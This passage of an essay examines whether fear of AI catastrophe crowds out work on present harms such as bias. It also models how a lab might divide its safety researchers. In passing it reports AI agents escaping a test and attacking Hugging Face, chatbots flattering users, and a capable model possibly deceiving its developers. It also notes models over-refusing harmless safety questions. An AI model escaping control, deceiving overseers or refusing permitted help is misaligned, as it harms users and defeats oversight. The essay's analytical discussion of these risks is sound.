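President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending both its reporting rules for powerful models and its provisions on civil rights. Grunewald's best example was therefore short-lived. Fear of extinction had nothing to do with its end, although some critics had seen Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, who has warned of AI catastrophe for years, as a sign that existential risk was taking over American policy.

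Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, supports the critics much better. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the meeting would focus on misuse, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, and on loss of control. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes". Three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Jack Stilgoe, who suggested deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as other priorities.

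Concern about frontier risk clearly gave present harms a smaller place at Bletchley than they would have had at a general summit on AI. It is less clear whether this set back efforts to address them. The organisers had room for about 100 people over two days, and preventing an engineered pandemic requires international agreement more than fixing a biased hiring tool does. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that officials justified the narrow scope by pointing to other forums, such as the G7's. One of the processes they had in mind, at the Council of Europe, produced a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024, and Britain was among the first to sign it. The summits soon broadened too, and by the Paris meeting of February 2025 catastrophe was only a small part of the programme.

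But relying on "existing processes" gives little assurance if nobody checks on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that defining safety mainly in terms of extreme risks would in practice exclude all existing AI systems from international governance. Britain's next decision gave some support to this worry.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to Parliament, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that he insisted the institute's work would not change. Michael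 Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute responded that it was unclear whether the government still had any plan for the harms the institute would no longer focus on.

Bias did lose ground. Talk of catastrophe helped create the institute, which grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start. But the change in 2025 had other causes. Fortune (2025) reports that Kyle presented it as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". In the same week, Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The government would have been very unlikely to drop the word "safety" if it had become more afraid of extinction. The change also brought more attention to one present harm, because the institute set up a new team on criminal misuse, which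 will study how to stop people from making child sexual abuse images with AI.

The last case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells companies how to meet their duties under the AI Act. A December 2024 draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that makers of the most capable models had to assess. A March 2025 draft moved it, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to an optional list. The compulsory list now had four items: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Under the final version, published in July 2025, companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but only the four listed risks require a full assessment in every case.

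Frontier risks stayed on the code's list while discrimination was dropped, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extinction, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. However, large technology companies and the American government were pressing for a lighter code, and removing any item from the list made it lighter. The drafters also had a legal reason to drop discrimination, because the Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and a company doesn't need a powerful model to discriminate. The American hospital score, for example, was much simpler than a chatbot.

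The Act deals with biased hiring and lending software separately, under its rules for high-risk uses. In November 2025, before most of those rules had taken effect, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months to help businesses. Much like the UK, the EU had left discrimination out of its rules for frontier AI because other rules would cover it, and then weakened or postponed the other rules. Concern about catastrophe didn't cause the delay, but it helped to separate discrimination from what governments were calling "safety", which may have made discrimination easier to drop later.

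A comparison with child protection makes explanations based on officials' limited time less convincing. In the same years that discrimination lost its place in the British institute and the European code, governments did more about sexual images. The United States passed its law on removing intimate deepfakes, the EU banned "nudification" tools, and Britain created its criminal misuse team. If warnings about extinction had used up officials' time, work on both kinds of present harm should have suffered. Party politics explains the difference better. Trump's government opposes many rules against discrimination, and the British announcement mentioned bias alongside freedom of speech, but hardly any politician wants to defend fake nude pictures of children.

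### When one cause helps the other

Alarm about catastrophe can also bring attention to present harms. Vice-President Kamala Harris presented the foundations' $200 million announcement in London on the first day of the 2023 Bletchley summit. In her speech she described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" The foundations already supported such work, so the summit doesn't account for most of the money, but it gave Harris a large audience for an argument about present harms.

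Campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The result may be somewhat out of date because it predates the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Even so, a group that wants a law on frontier AI would do well to find allies who care about children's safety.

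Child-safety groups and AI safety groups have already been allies in American politics. In the summer of 2025, both opposed a ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering, the first because it threatened laws on chatbots and deepfakes, and the second because it threatened laws on frontier models. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced two bills within about a month of each other, one to keep companion chatbots away from minors and another to make developers test advanced systems for dangers that include loss of control. If concern about catastrophe were drawing legislators away from present harms, we would expect to see it in these two senators, but they worked on both.

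The alliance continued in 2026. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports more AI regulation. One of the group's first advertising campaigns supported Senator Marsha Blackburn, who is best known in technology policy for her work on children's online safety. The October lawsuit by eight states against OpenAI also combined claims about harm to children with claims about the Hugging Face breach. Each set of claims may strengthen the other. For example, a jury that hears how OpenAI lost track of its agents might more readily believe that it was careless with teenagers.

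Some organisations that work on present harms also take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch says it does, though it objects to how much attention superintelligence gets. For groups like this, a joint campaign on independent audits or whistleblower protection would help address both present harms and long-term risks.

These alliances don't help everyone equally, however. Campaigners focus on children and jobs because those subjects move voters, and they have less reason to take up the cases of rejected job applicants over 40 or patients with biased medical scores. Trump's campaign against state AI laws, for example, spares those on child safety but not Colorado's law on discrimination.

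## How a company should divide its safety effort

A donor who moves money to a neglected problem usually owes nothing to the people who would otherwise have received it. But if an AI company moves ten researchers from chatbot safety to loss of control, its own product may hurt more people, and nobody outside the company has the conversation logs those researchers were using. Some of their chatbot work may also have been helping to prevent loss of control.

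### Duties not to harm and duties to help

Moral philosophers distinguish duties not to harm people (negative duties) from duties to help them (positive duties). Most people think it is worse for a driver to knock down a cyclist, which violates a negative duty, than to pass an injured cyclist without stopping, which violates a positive one. They also think that the driver who knocked the cyclist down should pay the hospital bill, even if spending the money on malaria nets would save more lives.

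According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost everyone who rejects consequentialism disagrees. Donors can usually ignore this dispute because they caused neither biased hiring software nor the risk of an AI takeover, but a company can't ignore it when its own chatbot has hurt someone.

Manufacturers owe their customers a duty of care, which requires precautions against foreseeable harm. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies the same duty to AI developers. For example, the developer of an AI financial adviser has to consider that it may take risks with a client's savings that the client would not have accepted. Poor replies to suicidal users are also foreseeable. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of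 possible suicidal planning or intent, so even a low rate of bad replies would affect many people.

This seems to put product harm first, but only if someone else is responsible for the catastrophic risk. A company that trains the most capable models helps create that risk. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers of civilian AI are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of it in armed conflict, and must take feasible steps to address them. By the same reasoning, a company that tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons is responsible for addressing that use, because the testing shows that the company can foresee it.

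The company might reply that its work adds no risk because a rival would build the same model anyway. But if a company's chatbot encouraged self-harm and a user died, few people would accept the same defense, that some competitor would have sold a chatbot like it.

If both duties are the company's own, the distinction between harming and helping no longer gives priority to preventing product harm, and the company has to consider how likely and how large each harm is. But it still can't reason quite like a donor, for whom each person working on a problem weakens the case for adding another. Outside help reduces what the company must do only if it makes people safer. A factory that pollutes a river can't stop treating its waste just because volunteers have started cleaning the water downstream.

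A company can also avoid doing harm by holding back, whereas a donor can't prevent malaria by refraining from something. If a company has too few researchers to make a model safe, it can delay the release. For frontier risk it may have to stop earlier, because a model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company therefore has to decide how large its safety budget should be as well as how to divide it. One that says it must neglect either its users or the risk of catastrophe may be releasing models too fast.

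None of this requires a company to prevent every harm. Carmakers, for example, may sell cars even though some will crash. The most sensible reading is probably that a company has a duty to put a minimum of effort into preventing each kind of harm, and can then assign its remaining people where they do the most good.

### What only the company can study

OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A university team that collected 100,000 messages from volunteers would expect about ten such messages, far too few to tell whether a new model handles them better than the old one. People in a crisis may also be less willing to volunteer.

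Companies can study such rare conversations in bulk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. They looked for signs that Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of giving users false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution or wrote their romantic messages in full.

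But conversation logs rarely show what happens next. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they couldn't see whether people acted on what they had read, although a few users came back and said they regretted sending a message the AI had written. Outside researchers could follow people for months and interview them. They could also help judge the replies, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time. *Who's in Charge?* had four authors, two of whom worked outside Anthropic, so companies can let outsiders take part.

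In Europe, OpenAI may soon have to share ChatGPT data with outside researchers. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT would have to meet the Digital Services Act's strictest requirements by January 2027, including assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Approved researchers will then be able to request data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unclear whether the rules also cover ordinary chats. If they don't, researchers may be able to study how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not how it responds to suicidal teenagers.

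Outsiders have a similar problem with unreleased frontier models, which they can test only if the company invites them. The public had no access to the test in which OpenAI's agents escaped, and outside investigators arrived after the attack. But outsiders can do a lot of frontier work without such access. They can draft laws, screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, or look for hidden goals in models that anyone can download. An older model is often a good substitute for a new one, unless researchers want to study an ability that only the new one has. Outsiders have no comparable substitute for the real conversations of people in distress.

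A company should therefore prioritize work that needs its conversation logs or unreleased models. It has less reason to spend its researchers' time on alignment experiments that a university could run on a public model.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of company data and giving auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements. Regulators would have the power to demand the data they need. Companies would get legal protection for sharing, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Researchers could use this data to look for bias and for early signs that users had found ways around a model's most important safeguards.

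### Work that helps with both problems

Research on honesty is probably the best example of work that serves both purposes. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Even a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes preferred the more harmful answer. Training on approval can therefore reward flattery, as it did with GPT-4o. A more capable system might learn to tell its developers that its work is safe when it isn't. Better ways to reward accuracy could help with both problems, though a chatbot that no longer flatters users might still deceive its developers.

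Better oversight inside the company would also help. Employees need the same protection from dismissal whether they learn that managers have hidden a rise in suicidal conversations or an AI agent's escape. Auditors who can inspect internal records can look for both, and one reporting system can collect both kinds of incident. But a system that requires staff to report only events that could kill 50 people will miss most product harms.

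Some risks don't clearly belong to either a trust-and-safety team or a frontier team. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The first two can vary separately:

| | Effects soon | Effects far in the future |
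|---|---|---|
| Today's AI | A biased score denies a patient extra care | Decades of biased decisions make inequality very hard to reverse |
| Much more advanced AI | An AI agent shuts down a power grid | People permanently lose control of AI |

Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect the long-term effects of today's AI, and companies could easily do the same. Moderators look for bad conversations and frontier researchers look for dangerous abilities, so both may miss that millions of people are slowly handing over their moral decisions to chatbots. Google's safety plan, for example, leaves out risks that arise from many people and systems interacting.

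Today's AI might also make a later catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that increases existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself, such as a war between great powers. In one of their examples, social media algorithms spread false claims about vaccines and weaken trust in government, so people cooperate less in the next pandemic. In another, countries racing to build AI neglect safety and become more likely to fight.

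Even a small effect of this kind could matter. Suppose that pandemics have a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction this century, and that misinformation from AI products makes this 1% more likely. The extra risk is one in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths among people alive today. But nobody has measured the effect, and it could be zero. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe plausible chains of events without estimating how strong the links are, and their examples of misinformation mostly involve social media rather than chatbots.

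Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that lesser harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" story, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. In an example set in 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven attack then cuts off power on three continents, markets collapse and countries go to war.

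One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world economy recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse could be irreversible. The final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario is also an enormous cyberattack, which frontier teams already try to prevent, so the argument is strongest as a reason to care how well society could cope with one. It gives companies more reason to work on manipulation and lost trust than on product harms that don't weaken society as a whole.

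It is hard to say how much each company owes for harm that builds up in this way. Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties*, notes that the traditional idea of harm involves separate actions by individuals, whereas people now contribute to distant harms such as climate change through their ordinary habits. A company can't excuse itself just because its share of the damage is small. But it can't work out how many researchers to assign just from knowing that it has a duty to do something about lost public trust.

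### When the aims conflict

The clearest conflict is over whether to publish model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If a company publishes them, a university can test the model for bias without asking permission, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to anyone. But someone who wants to build a biological weapon can retrain the model to stop refusing to help, and the company can't take the copies back. Publishing weights can also increase product harm, since people who make fake nudes benefit from a model that nobody monitors. A company could reasonably publish a model that gives attackers little they can't already download, and keep a more dangerous one private while letting auditors inspect it.

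Monitoring creates another conflict, between preventing attacks and protecting privacy. To catch someone who plans an attack over many conversations, a company has to store and scan users' conversations, including those about illnesses and affairs. A tool that reports only general patterns protects privacy better but won't identify the attacker. People who worry only about existential risk face this dilemma too, because AI surveillance could help create a permanent dictatorship, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn.

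A safeguard against one harm can also weaken protection against another. A model that refuses too many questions about toxic chemicals may not tell someone which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

On a larger scale, Kasirzadeh thinks a sudden AI catastrophe calls for central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulating harm calls for many regulators who watch different parts of society and share what they find. Kasirzadeh would combine the two, which seems possible, but central control could give more power to a few governments and companies, and concentrated power is one of the dangers in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

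### Dividing 100 researchers

In an invented example, a lab has 100 safety researchers to divide between frontier risk and the harms of its own products. Outside the lab, 300 people work on frontier risk and 20 on product harm. The lab gives frontier risk a weight of 3 and product harm a weight of 1, which means that doubling all the work on frontier risk would do three times as much good as doubling all the work on product harm. Returns are logarithmic, so one more person's contribution is the weight divided by the number of people already working on that problem.

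If x of the lab's researchers work on frontier risk, 100 − x work on product harm. The totals, including outsiders, are 300 + x and 120 − x. At the best split, one more researcher would do equal good on either problem:

3 / (300 + x) = 1 / (120 − x)

360 − 3x = 300 + x

x = 15

The lab should therefore put 15 people on frontier risk and 85 on product harm, although it considers frontier risk three times as important. Counting outsiders, 420 people work on the two problems, and a 3-to-1 split would put 315 on frontier risk and 105 on product harm. Outsiders already provide 300 of the 315, so the lab needs to add only 15.

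If 200 outsiders worked on the lab's product harms, the total would be 600 people, and the ideal division would be 450 on frontier risk and 150 on product harm. Product harm would already have more than its share, so all 100 of the lab's researchers should work on frontier risk. If 20 outsiders worked on product harm but frontier risk were weighted 10 to 1, the ideal division of 420 people would be about 382 on frontier risk and 38 on product harm, so the lab should put 82 researchers on frontier risk and 18 on product harm.

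Outsiders' access can change these results a great deal. If 200 outsiders work on product harm but each achieves only a tenth as much as an employee because they lack the logs, they count as 20 employees, and the lab's best split goes from 100 staff on frontier risk and 0 on product harm back to 15 and 85. If the 300 outsiders on frontier risk also achieve only half as much as employees because they can't test unreleased models, they count as 150, and the lab should divide its staff almost evenly.

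The last column of the table adds the lab's duty to take reasonable care of its users, on the assumption that this requires at least 30 people working on product harm.

| Weight, frontier to product | Outsiders on frontier risk, as employee equivalents | Outsiders on product harm, as employee equivalents | Best split, frontier and product | Best split with at least 30 on product harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
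| 3 to 1 | 300 | 20 | 15 and 85 | 15 and 85 |
| 3 to 1 | 300 | 200 | 100 and 0 | 70 and 30 |
| 10 to 1 | 300 | 20 | 82 and 18 | 70 and 30 |
| 3 to 1 | 150 | 20 | 52.5 and 47.5 | 52.5 and 47.5 |

Some projects help with both problems, which makes them more valuable than the split suggests. When the lab has divided its people 15 and 85, one more researcher would do equal good on either problem. Research on honesty that is 60% as useful as specialised work on each problem would then do 120% as much good in total as specialised work on one. The lab should fund it even though a specialist in either field could call it second best.

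The two camps disagree most about how much weight to give frontier risk relative to product harm. If 300 outsiders work on frontier risk and 20 on product harm, a lab should put nobody on frontier risk if the weight is below 2.5, and everybody if it is above 20. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could easily choose 1, while many longtermists would choose far more than 20. Requiring a minimum level of work on product harm makes the most difference at labs with such high weights.

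Surveys of experts don't settle the weight. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. They gave every risk more than a 5% chance even with practical safeguards, so they rated dangerous capabilities at most about four times as likely as any other risk to cause a catastrophe. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the survey counts extinction the same as an extremely expensive wave of fraud, which makes it weak support for a weight of 3.

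The camps also disagree about how much outsiders achieve. Bender and Hanna dismiss much industry-funded research as junk science, so they would count fewer than 300 useful outsiders working on frontier risk. Contrary to their aim, this would be a reason for the lab to put more of its own people on that risk, unless its own research were no better. Those who would leave product harm to outsiders need to show that outsiders have the data to deal with it.

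The two camps argue much less about how quickly returns diminish, but this affects the split almost as much as the weight does. If the benefit grew with the square root of effort, as Wagner-Döbler found in young fields, the best split under the original numbers would be 78 people on frontier risk and 22 on product harm. That change would move 63 researchers, nearly as many as raising the weight from 3 to 10 would.
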